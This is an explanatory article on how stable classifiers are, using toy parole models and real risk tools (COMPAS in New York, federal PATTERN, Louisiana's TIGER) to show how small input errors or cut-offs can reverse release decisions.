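# Stability of classifiers: when a small change in the input reverses a decision such as parole

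## What it means for a yes-or-no decision to be stable

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a small number of classes. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam", and a parole tool labels a prisoner's file "release" or "deny". The classifier is stable at a particular input if small changes to that input, which researchers call perturbations, don't change its output. It is unstable there if some small change reverses the output. Stability matters in parole because files contain clerical errors and close judgement calls, such as whether a scuffle in the canteen counts as one infraction or two, and a decision that depends on one of these is hard to defend to the person it keeps in prison.

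Much of the research concerns neural networks, the family of models behind image recognition and chatbots. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, report that most off-the-shelf networks are unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the input can change the output dramatically. This instability is harder to measure than to describe, because a yes-or-no answer cannot change slightly. The answer is usually based on a number that can change slightly, but either one can be stable without the other.

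### Two models that agree about everyone

Most classifiers compute a number for each case, the score, and compare it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. Suppose a parole authority rates every prisoner from 0 to 100 on criminal history and on conduct in prison, with higher ratings for worse records. It divides both ratings by 100, so each prisoner has two inputs, x1 and x2, between 0 and 1. Data made of named fields like these, unlike images or text, are called tabular.

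The simplest way to combine the two fields is a weighted sum:

linear score = 8(x1 + x2 − 0.95)

Modellers often convert a score into a probability of reoffending with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5. The authority denies parole when the probability is above 0.5, which is the same as denying it when the score is above 0.

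A neural network computes its score in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple bent function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest as they are. In practice an algorithm sets the weights by training, that is, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. A network with hand-picked weights and two units in its middle layer is small enough to work through on paper:

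h1 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 9)

h2 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10)

score = 8(h1 − h2) − 4

While x1 + x2 is below 0.9, both units give 0 and the score stays at −4. Between 0.9 and 1, only h1 is active, and the score climbs from −4 to 4. Above 1, the second unit grows as fast as the first and cancels any further rise, so the score stays at 4. The score crosses zero where h1 = 0.5, which is the line x1 + x2 = 0.95. The linear score crosses zero on the same line. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer changes, and since the two models share it, they release and deny the same people.

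Prisoner A has inputs 0.45 and 0.49. For A, h1 = 4.5 + 4.9 − 9 = 0.4 and h2 = 0, so the network's score is 8 × 0.4 − 4 = −0.8 and the probability is 0.31. Prisoner B has the same criminal history and a conduct rating two points worse, 0.51. For B, h1 = 0.6, the score is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. The table also includes two prisoners far from the boundary.

| Prisoner | x1 | x2 | Probability, network | Probability, linear score | Decision under both |
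|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.48 | release |
| B | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.52 | deny |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | release |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.94 | deny |

A and B differ by two points out of 100 on one rating, and both models give them opposite decisions. If the authority sees only "release" or "deny", it cannot tell the models apart, and B has the same complaint against either. No choice of slope would remove that complaint, because any rule that releases some people and denies others must have a cut-off somewhere, and a small change can reverse the decision for anyone close to it.

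The linear model's probability, however, changes by only 0.04 between A and B, while the network's changes by 0.38. A board member who reads 0.48 for one prisoner and 0.52 for the other can see that the cases are nearly alike and that the tool gives little indication of whether either will reoffend. With 0.31 and 0.69, the board member sees a fairly good risk and a fairly bad one. If reoffending really does jump once the combined rating passes 90 points, the network is right to separate the two cases, and the linear model understates the difference. If it does not jump, the network is needlessly steep and makes a trivial difference between the prisoners look serious.

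Steepness also varies from one input to another. For prisoner C, two more points on the conduct rating don't change the network's probability, while the linear model's rises from 0.027 to 0.031. By this test, the network is more stable than the linear model at C but much less stable at A. The network's steep band, where x1 + x2 lies between 0.9 and 1, covers 9.5 percent of the square of possible inputs, so someone who tested the network on randomly chosen files would find it flat about nine times in ten.

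### Slope

The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input rises. It is (8, 8) everywhere for the linear model, and for the network it is (80, 80) inside the steep band and (0, 0) outside it. The gradient can be read as an arrow pointing in the direction that increases the score fastest, which here is towards worse ratings in both fields at once.

Turning a gradient into a single slope requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change to several inputs. The Euclidean norm, or 2-norm, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change in any one field, and the 1-norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes in all fields. Under the Euclidean norm, the network's steepest slope is 80√2 (about 113), ten times the linear score's 8√2 (about 11.3).

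The largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over every pair of inputs in the domain, is the Lipschitz constant. In symbols, a function Φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

L is 113 for the network's score and 11.3 for the other. L is a score's steepest rate of change anywhere in the domain, so that one narrow band makes the network's L 113, however flat its score is elsewhere.

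Computing L exactly is intractable for a network of realistic size, so people use bounds. The easiest bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers. In the toy network, the first layer has a constant of 20 and the output layer has one of 8√2, so the product is about 226, twice the true figure. The product is too large because it assumes that both layers can stretch the same change by their maximum amounts. The first layer stretches distances most when h1 and h2 rise together, but the output layer subtracts one from the other. Ehrhardt and colleagues note the criticism that such bounds are too pessimistic to be very useful in practice, and the overestimate can compound as layers are added.

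### Distance to a different answer

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin of an input as its distance to the nearest input that receives a different answer. In a parole case, the margin is the number of rating points by which the prisoner's file would have had to differ to reverse the decision. A prisoner has more reason to care about this than about slope itself. Ehrhardt and colleagues instead use "margin" for the gap between the scores of the two leading classes, which has different units.

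Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, derive the size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary when the score is linear near the input. For any p-norm, it is the absolute value of the score divided by the size of the gradient, measured in a partner norm. The Euclidean norm is its own partner, and the partner of the maximum norm is the 1-norm. The network gives A a score of −0.8, with gradient (80, 80), so A's Euclidean margin is 0.8/113, or about 0.0071. In the maximum norm the margin is 0.8/160 = 0.005, so raising each field by half a rating point would bring A to the boundary.

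The linear model gives the same two results, 0.08/11.3 and 0.08/16. Its slope and its score for A are both a tenth of the network's, so the ratios are unchanged, as they must be when two models share a boundary.

The choice of norm is a claim about which errors are plausible. If a clerk might misjudge every field by a little, the maximum norm fits. If only one field might be wrong, the 1-norm fits better, and A's margin is a full rating point, 0.01. With two fields, the choice changes the margin by at most a factor of two, but with the many thousands of numbers in an image, the factor can be far larger. These margins also don't account for ratings being whole numbers, which means A cannot receive half a point more. One extra point puts A exactly on the boundary, where the probability is 0.5 and the authority still grants release, so it takes two points to reverse the decision. For tabular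 data, the computed margin can therefore be smaller than any change that could occur in a real file.

Whether a change reverses a decision depends on its direction as well as its size. Raising A's criminal-history rating by two points and lowering the conduct rating by two changes neither score, because the change is parallel to the boundary. Raising both by 0.6 of a point is a smaller change, but it makes both models deny parole. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in a direction chosen to change the classifier's answer. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require an attacker, although research on images usually involves one.

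The Lipschitz constant and the margin meet in an inequality. If a score can change by at most L for each unit of distance, then it takes a distance of at least |score|/L to bring it to zero:

margin ≥ |score| / L

When each class has its own score, as in most image classifiers, Ehrhardt and colleagues give the safe distance as half the gap between the two highest scores divided by L, since one score may fall while the other rises. Either formula gives a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the answer for this input. For A the certificate is exact, because the network's score rises at its steepest rate all the way from A to the boundary. The network gives C a score of −4, so the certified distance is 4/113, or 0.035, while the true margin is 0.318, nine times as long. The linear model certifies C's full 0.318. Although the network's steepness changes no decision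 here, it means the authority can guarantee C a much smaller distance than it could with the linear score.

The ratio is safer to quote than L alone. As von Berg and colleagues point out, multiplying a score by a positive constant multiplies the Lipschitz constant too, but changes no decisions. In the toy models, multiplying the linear score by ten gives 80(x1 + x2) − 76, which is exactly the network's formula inside the steep band. The slope rises from 11.3 to 113, and every prisoner gets the same decision as before. A large Lipschitz constant reported without the scores therefore doesn't show how close anyone is to a different decision.

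### The condition number

Numerical analysts met the same problem long before anyone trained a network on prison records, and their measure is the condition number. As Nicholas Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, explains, it gives the sensitivity of a solution to small perturbations of the data, and it depends on the problem, on the input, on the norm, and on whether one counts changes in absolute or relative terms. For a smooth function f the relative version at input x is

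cond(f, x) = ‖x‖ ‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where J(x) is the table of all the function's slopes at x, which for a single score is just the gradient. A problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. Bastounis and colleagues regard adversarial examples as ill-conditioning under another name.

The condition number of the score at A is about 94 in both models, so a change of 0.1 percent in A's file, in the worst direction, changes the score by about 9.4 percent. The models agree because A's margin in both is 1.06 percent of the length of A's input vector, and the condition number is the reciprocal of that ratio. Higham mentions a similar relation for several standard problems, including matrix inversion, where the condition number is the reciprocal of the relative distance to the nearest problem for which it is infinite. For a score, the condition number is infinite at the decision boundary,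 where the score is zero and any change in it is infinitely large by comparison.

When the output is the probability instead of the score, the models' condition numbers at A differ, at about 52 for the network and about 4 for the linear model. The relative condition number of the score reflects only A's closeness to the cut-off, while that of the probability also reflects the network's steepness. Reports of a classifier's condition number therefore need to state which output it belongs to.

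### When the output is only a label

All these measures of slope apply to a score. They break down if the classifier is only a function from files to labels, and Liu and Hansen (2025) build their argument on this breakdown in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* If 1 means "deny" and 0 means "release", then the outputs for two prisoners on opposite sides of the boundary differ by 1. If the prisoners are a distance d apart, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is 1/d. This ratio is 100 for prisoners 0.01 apart and 10,000 for prisoners 0.0001 apart, and there are always closer pairs. Hence every classifier that gives more than one answer on a connected domain (a domain all in one piece) has an infinite Lipschitz constant, whether its rule is sensible or absurd.

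One way to avoid this problem is to assume a gap between the classes, so that inputs with different labels are always at least some fixed distance apart. Liu and Hansen respond with the example of a step function on the real line with the interval between −ε and ε removed from its domain. Its Lipschitz constant is finite, 1/(2ε), but it grows without limit as ε shrinks, and one should expect the gap in real data to shrink as more cases are added. They also change the upper class's label from 1 to 1000, which makes the constant a thousand times larger without changing the classification problem.

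The objection does not apply to a Lipschitz constant for the score, which most practical work tries to control, but the rescaling problem does. One version of the constant is therefore always infinite, and the other is arbitrary until someone fixes the scale. The margin avoids both problems because it depends on neither the names of the labels nor the size of the score. Liu and Hansen therefore define class stability as the integral of the margin over the domain, counting all points outside the domain as one additional class.

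Liu and Hansen try the measure on three functions that label each number from −1 to 1 as either 1 or 2. The first is a step function that gives negative numbers the label 1 and all others the label 2. The nearest different answer to a point x lies either at the step in the middle or just beyond the end of the interval, so the margin is the smaller of |x| and 1 − |x|. The graph of the margin forms two triangles, each with base 1 and height 0.5, and their total area, the class stability, is 0.5. The second function is the same step with the labels swapped at two isolated points, −0.5 and 0.5. The graph then has four triangles with base 0.5 and height 0.25, and the class stability falls to 0.25. The third function keeps the step's labels for rational numbers and swaps them for irrational numbers. Every interval contains both kinds of number, so every margin is zero and so is the class stability.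 Liu and Hansen print the values as 1, 0.5 and 0, which do not follow from their rule about points outside the domain, but the order and proportions are the same.

Two points halve the second function's class stability, even though they make up none of the interval's length. Liu and Hansen offer an alternative version that ignores exceptions of zero total length. Under that version all three functions score 0.5, including the one they chose as the worst imaginable. The alternative is reasonable up to a point for measurements that can take any value, since hardly anything lands on 0.5 exactly. But when ratings are in whole points, many prisoners may have a conduct rating of exactly 50, and a rule that gives the wrong decision at that one value has a real defect.

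Moving the step, where the label changes, from 0 to −0.5 raises the class stability from 0.5 to 0.625, because most of the interval is then further from the step. If every point gets the same label, the class stability reaches 1, the highest value possible on this interval. The most stable parole rule is therefore one that denies everyone or releases everyone. *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties* (2014), a paper on a method that classifies each case by its most similar past cases, contains the corresponding warning about training, that a method can be stable but inaccurate. A stability figure is therefore meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure.

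von Berg and colleagues change the definition in one respect that matters for use. They average the margin over the cases that actually occur instead of integrating over every possible input, so an empty corner of the square no longer counts and a crowded one counts heavily. To estimate the average for a real network they take each test input, search for a label-changing perturbation of a given size, and enlarge the size step by step until the search succeeds. Such a search can miss a closer perturbation but cannot invent one, so the error is towards making the classifier look more stable than it is.

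The toy models show two limitations of class stability. First, the network and the linear score have the same boundary and therefore the same class stability, whatever their slopes, so the measure does not account for the board member who reads 0.31 and 0.69. Second, class stability is an average, so it can be high for the whole prison population even though A is only half a point from the boundary.

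### Changing the file, the training data, or nothing

So far the model has stayed fixed while the file changed. Most work on adversarial examples uses "stability" in this sense, which is input stability. Statisticians generally use the word differently. In *Stability*, Yu (2013) takes statistical stability to mean that conclusions hold up under appropriate perturbations of the data, and insists that the term has a definite meaning only relative to a stated aim and a stated perturbation. Yu's example is a set of brain scans from volunteers watching films. The team had to judge how much to scan, and a finding about the brain should not depend on whether they collected two hours of scans or ten minutes more or less. Here the data are the whole collection from which researchers build a model. For parole, that collection is the archive of past prisoners, and the corresponding property is training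 stability, which means that small changes to the training data or the training procedure leave the model's answers unchanged.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define stability precisely for a learning algorithm, which takes a training set as input and outputs a model. They compare the model trained on the full set with the model trained after one record is deleted, using the loss, a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction. The algorithm has uniform stability β if the loss never changes by more than β, for any training set of the given size, any deleted record and any new case. They call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of records in the training set. Their purpose was to bound how far a model's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training cases, not to study the individual whose answer changes after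 the deletion.

Huang and Vishnoi (2019) consider that individual in *Stable and Fair Classification*, which they motivate partly with judicial decisions. They define prediction stability as a limit on the probability that two models, trained on sets that differ in a single record, give a randomly drawn person different labels. They also prove a link between the two notions. If swapping one record can move any score by at most some amount, then only people whose scores lie within that amount of the threshold can receive a different label. Suppose the amount were 0.1 for both toy models. A's score is −0.08 under the linear model, so A could lose parole because of a stranger's record. Under the network, A's score is −0.8, so the label could not change. The steep model would then be better for A, but assuming the same amount for both models favors it, since retraining might move a score with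 a slope of 113 more than one with a slope of 11.3.

*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) shows that a classifier's labels can be unstable even when its probabilities are stable. The last step of a classifier picks the class with the highest probability. This step is discontinuous, so probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 give opposite answers. Even a tiny change in the probabilities can change the label for someone close enough to the threshold. Soloff, Barber and Willett propose letting the classifier return more than one label when the case is ambiguous. A parole tool would then decline to choose between "release" and "deny" for people like A and B, and someone else would have to decide. Researchers have tested several kinds of model to see how often retraining reverses real decisions.

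A decision can also change when nobody has altered the file or the training data. A model has run-to-run stability if it gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. The toy network and any printed scoresheet have this stability, because the same sums give the same result. Models that draw random numbers while composing an answer, as language models commonly do, may lack it.

The nearest idea in older mathematics concerns rounding. Higham (2020) explains in *What is Numerical Stability?* that numerical analysts apply the term "stability" to an algorithm, not to the problem it solves. The term refers to how errors that arise during the calculation affect the result. The best-behaved algorithms are backward stable, which means that the answer they compute is the exact answer for a slightly different input. If the calculation is backward stable, rounding can reverse a decision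 only when the prisoner's margin is smaller than the equivalent change to the file. On an ordinary computer, which carries about sixteen significant digits, that change is tiny compared with A's 0.005. There is no such guarantee for randomness in a language model, so the margin does not protect against it.

A classifier can have one of the three properties and lack another. Liu and Hansen's third function is a fixed rule with no training behind it, so no archive can alter it and it answers every repeated question the same way, yet it has no input stability anywhere. A very gentle linear score may give most people ample margins, but its exact position may depend on a few dozen records that happened to be in the archive. Each property therefore needs its own check. A reviewer who submits B's file again and receives the same denial has tested only run-to-run stability. The reviewer must alter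 the file to learn about B's margin, and someone must retrain the model to learn whether the denial depends on the particular archive.

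## A New York parole score with one wrong answer

In 2016 New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner at Eastern Correctional Facility with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler attributed the denial to a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Rodríguez found that one of the inputs to his assessment was wrong, but he could not persuade anyone to correct it. He also could not show how much the error affected his score, because the program's maker, Northpointe, treats the weights of the inputs as a trade secret. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and argued for release despite it. The board granted him parole, and he left prison in mid-May.

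Rodríguez knew which answer was wrong and what it should have been, but not how the error affected his score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that he was denied parole because of a miscalculated score, but Wexler's account does not establish this. Wexler does not report what score the right answer would have produced, and it might have been the same. Even a lower score might not have changed the board's decision. The board released him at the second hearing with the high score still in his file, so the score alone did not determine the outcome.

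Publishing the weights would have shown how much the answer mattered. Someone with access to the software could also have found out by entering the questionnaire twice, once with each answer, and comparing the scores. Wexler also points out that in civil cases companies often disclose trade secrets to the other side under a protective order, which limits what the recipient may do with them, and argues for the same arrangement in criminal justice. The secrecy continued after the case, and in 2023 the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticizing the board's use of a version called COMPAS Re-entry, according to Fordham Law News' *Prof. Martha Rayner Says “Parole Board should not be able to outsource parole decisions”* (2023).

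### How COMPAS turns answers into a score

COMPAS starts from a questionnaire with up to 137 items. Some come from official records, such as the number of past arrests, and others are subjective, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software combines related items into subscales and then combines some of the subscales with the person's age. Northpointe's own manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending, with the weights left as letters:

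violent risk = −(w1 × age) − (w2 × age at first arrest) + (w3 × history of violence) + (w4 × vocational and educational problems) + (w5 × history of noncompliance)

This is a weighted sum, like the linear score for prisoners A and B, not a neural network. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) similarly describes the company's pretrial scale as a regression equation. Any instability in COMPAS must therefore have a simpler source than layers of artificial neurons.

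In a later article, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker write that the violent score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. If the re-entry version is built similarly, most of the answers on Rodríguez's form could not have changed that score, but a few might have changed it a lot. Without the weights, he could not tell whether the wrong answer he had found was one of those few.

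The weighted sum produces a raw score, which can be any number. The software converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a norm group, a reference sample of other offenders. A 1 means the raw score falls in the lowest tenth of the group, and a 10 means the highest tenth. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each agency chooses its norm group, so the same answers can produce different scores at different agencies.

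The conversion can make a small difference in a person's history look much larger than it is. On the history-of-violence subscale, about half of Northpointe's national sample had the minimum raw score of 1. The company assigns tied scores to the lowest tenth they cover, so a raw score of 1 becomes a 1, and a raw score of 2 becomes a 6. One raw point moves the person from the bottom of "low" to the middle of "medium" on the chart an official reads. The ranking is still correct, because anyone with a 2 scores higher than about half the sample.

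The raw violent score is uneven in the same way. In the national sample, the fourth tenth spans only −2.2 to −2.0, while the highest spans −0.6 to 1.9. An extra 0.3 would move anyone in the fourth tenth up by at least one number but leave anyone already at 10 in place.

Age has a large effect on the score. The guide describes a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, whose history of violence is in the highest tenth but whose violent risk score is only 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, the score would be 8. Northpointe uses this example to explain results that officials may find counterintuitive, and the explanation is reasonable because younger people do reoffend more. It also means that an error in a birth date or arrest date could have serious consequences.

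The guide cites an independent study as evidence of reliability. People took the assessment twice, and the correlation between their first and second results averaged 0.88 across the COMPAS scales, compared with 0.64 for a rival instrument. But a few people's scores can change a lot even when the correlation for the whole group is high.

### Working out the formula from outside

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the hidden formula from public records in Broward County, Florida. The news organization ProPublica had published COMPAS scores for defendants there, and the researchers added probation data from the county clerk. They had all or most of the items for the criminal-history subscales, but none for education and work or for substance abuse.

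According to the guide, only the two age terms can lower a score, and their method relies on this. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has nothing else to add points. If the published formula were right, a plot of raw scores against age would have a straight lower edge, but the edge they found was curved. For the violent score, the edge fell by 0.205 a year until about age 22, 0.070 a year until about 35, 0.040 until about 48, and 0.026 after that.

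On these figures, a one-year error in a 20-year-old's age changes the raw score about as much as an eight-year error does for a 50-year-old. If Broward's raw scores are on the same scale as the national sample's, that one-year error changes the score by the full width of the fourth decile. Such a steep change with age would be justified if the risk of violence really falls that fast around 20, but the reconstruction cannot show whether it does.

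The researchers then subtracted the age curve and used several machine-learning methods to try to predict the remainder from criminal history. The predictions were poor, and they concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. This conclusion is less certain than the one about age, because they lacked many of the software's inputs and could not see how it combines the rest.

Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide's equation was an informal description for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they were right about age. Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers counted arrests instead, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history and accepted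 that cleaner data might reveal more.

The company responded to the criticism of secrecy by saying that every agency using its instruments has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues objected that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. If the company is right about this access, New York officials could have checked Rodríguez's answer for him.

### Wrong entries

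Some people in the Broward data had long records and low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but a violent score of 1. Rudin and colleagues argue that such a score should be impossible unless someone entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. Age can largely offset a violent history, as it did for Northpointe's 51-year-old, but he still scored 3. Alternatively, the score may be right and the record may belong to someone else. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) includes an acknowledgement that wrongly entered names and birth dates sometimes led to false matches between scores and criminal records.

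If 1 percent of answers are wrong and errors are independent, 75 percent of questionnaires with 137 items would contain at least one error, and 40 percent would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues therefore overstate how common errors would be when they suggest that even this rate could put several wrong entries on almost every long questionnaire. Still, 23 percent of violent scores, which depend on 26 items, would rest on at least one wrong answer.

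Such errors can also happen with a short, public formula. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone typed far too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial. When the formula is public, though, anyone with the file can find the error and work out its effect.

### A federal tool with published points

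The First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, required the Justice Department to rate the risk of every federal prisoner. The resulting tool is PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It affects how soon eligible prisoners can move to supervised release or home confinement, but it does not decide parole. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that version 1.3, introduced in May 2022, was still the latest in January 2026.

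The Federal Bureau of Prisons publishes the points for men in *Male PATTERN Risk Scoring* and the cut-offs in *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*. Each prisoner gets one total for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Each total falls into a category (minimum, low, medium or high), and the higher category counts. Here are the points for an invented man of 28:

| Item | Entry | General points | Violent points |
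|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 | 28 | 16 |
| Criminal history points | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Education | high-school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| Incident reports in the past ten years | one, minor, over a year old | 1 | 1 |
| Work programs | one | −1 | −1 |
| All other items | | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 34 | 17 |

"Low" runs from 6 to 39 on the general scale and from 8 to 24 on the violent scale, so the man is low risk. If his file showed four criminal history points (which federal courts assign for earlier sentences) instead of three, his general total would rise to 42 and his violent total to 20. "Medium" begins at 40 on the general scale, so that one change would make him medium risk.

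The change affects his time in prison. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programs. Those at minimum or low risk earn 5 more if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. For 360 days of participation, a prisoner would earn 180 days of credit at the higher rate and 120 at the lower. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before their credits can count.

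Because the points are public, the man can calculate the effect of any other error himself, which Rodríguez needed to do but could not. If staff counted his one incident report as two, he would gain one point on each scale and stay at low risk. If they wrongly recorded his offense as violent, his totals would be 39 and 24, the highest that still count as low risk on the two scales. If they entered a birth date that made him 25, his general total would be 41, which is medium risk.

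The example also shows the difference between being close to a cut-off and having a score that rises unevenly. A prisoner with two criminal history points and an otherwise identical file also has a general total of 34, but he needs two more history points to reach medium risk, while the man with three needs only one. This is because PATTERN groups history points into brackets. Moving from two to three adds nothing to the total, moving from three to four adds 8, and moving from four to six adds nothing. If the tool spread those 8 points evenly over three history points, one more history point would raise the man's total only to about 37, and he would stay at low risk.

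Hamilton (2022), in *Written Testimony of Melissa Hamilton*, told Congress that mistakes in an earlier version of PATTERN had put 14,170 people in the wrong category. The mistakes included wrong point values and a wrong cut-off, and 37 of the tool's 60 possible item weights were incorrect. These mistakes changed the rule for everyone. Separately, staff errors in individual inputs or sums had caused more than 20 percent of prisoners to be mis-scored and misclassified.

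The Bureau has since automated the scoring, which now uses data pulled from prison records. This prevents arithmetic mistakes but not errors in the records. GAO found inaccuracies in the program participation data, which officials attributed to data entry. Completing one program that counts towards PATTERN takes 3 points off the general total, enough to bring the man with four history points from 42 to 39. If nobody recorded the program, he would stay at medium risk.

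### When one answer should matter

Sometimes one answer should change a person's risk category. PATTERN has a single item for history of violence, and changing it from "none" to serious violence within the past five years adds 7 points to the general score and 14 to the violent score. That would move the 28-year-old to medium risk on both scales. A tool that ignored the difference between a man with no history of violence and one who recently committed a serious act of it would be more stable but less useful. Counting changed entries is therefore a poor norm for this kind of data, because it treats a recent serious assault and an old minor infraction as changes of the same size.

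This defense works less well for the step from three criminal history points to four. It is hard to see why the fourth point should mean so much more than the fifth or sixth, which add nothing. A sudden rise in reoffending at four points would justify the step. The National Institute of Justice reports that PATTERN's accuracy, measured by the chance that it ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, is between 0.745 and 0.776. These figures are evidence that the tool ranks people reasonably well overall, but they do not show whether reoffending jumps between three and four points.

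The defense also does not cover a false entry. The more weight an answer deserves, the more harm a wrong one does, as the California case illustrates. Making the tool less sensitive to criminal history would have reduced the effect of the typing error, but it would also have discarded useful information about every defendant whose record was correct. Checking the entry would have avoided that loss. Wexler's article does not identify Rodríguez's wrong input, so we cannot tell from it whether that answer deserved much weight.

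The cut-offs are a matter of policy. Cyphert (2020), in *Reprogramming Recidivism*, notes that Congress did not say where to set them, which left the choice to the Attorney General and, in practice, to outside consultants. In January 2022 a Justice Department spokeswoman described moving them as a way to let more prisoners earn credits, according to WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022). The Attorney General changed the general cut-offs for men and women that April. Raising the start of "medium" from 40 to 43 would return the man with 42 points to low risk, but would leave someone else one entry away from medium.

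## Louisiana's parole cut-off and the human boards it displaced

PATTERN's cut-offs affect how soon a federal prisoner can move to supervised release. In Louisiana, a cut-off on a similar score determines whether a prisoner can go before the parole board at all. Since August 2024, the state has required a low-risk rating from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), a tool that the state corrections department developed with researchers at Louisiana State University.

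Calvin Alexander lost his parole hearing under this rule, ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News reported in 2025. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. Two months before the hearing, scheduled for September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because his TIGER score put him at moderate risk of reoffending.

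### From one vote to no hearing

Louisiana law already gave the rating some weight. A three-member panel could grant parole by two votes to one if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. A prisoner who missed any condition needed all three votes. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made a low-risk rating a condition of any parole and required a unanimous vote as well. A prisoner with a moderate rating, who could previously be paroled by a unanimous vote, no longer gets a hearing.

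The statute requires a "validated risk assessment instrument" approved by the corrections secretary, but it does not name TIGER or define low risk. This leaves the cut-off to the department, much as Congress left PATTERN's to the Attorney General. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the other conditions, all of which a prisoner can work towards: three years without a major disciplinary offense, 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it, any applicable substance abuse treatment, and a course or certificate in literacy, basic education or job skills.

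A companion law abolished parole for most offenses committed on or after August 1, 2024, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024). The TIGER cut-off therefore mainly affects people imprisoned for earlier offenses. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) extended the three-year disciplinary condition to several other routes to parole, including one for prisoners over 60, but left the low-risk condition unchanged.

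Applying the rule retroactively may violate the US Constitution, which prohibits laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that tying eligibility to a score that prisoners cannot lower appears to do this, since the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a challenge to a retroactive parole rule depends on whether the rule creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Prisoners like Alexander have a stronger argument than the prisoner in that case, because Louisiana has removed their hearings, while Georgia had only lengthened the wait between hearings.

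State senator Patrick McMath, the bill's author, defended it by telling a Senate committee that unrealistic petitions were keeping the board from giving priority to the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica found that the board's caseload had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, which weakens his argument, although a smaller caseload can still contain many unrealistic petitions. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said that the changes would improve public safety. The House passed the bill by 72 votes to 31, according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024), and Governor Jeff Landry, who had campaigned against early release, signed it that March.

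### What goes into the score

TIGER's inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and previous parole revocations, according to ProPublica. Revocations count heavily, and Alexander had violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. None of the listed inputs covers his eyesight, his wheelchair or the classes he took.

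The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the attorney Keith Nordyke built TIGER using 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article from LSU, reports that the tool is accurate 80 percent of the time or more, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question form it replaced. If accuracy here means the share of people whose outcome the tool predicts correctly, 80 percent is well above the 58 percent that would come from predicting that nobody returns to prison, given the 42 percent return rate LSU reports. The tool would still be wrong about as many as one person in five.

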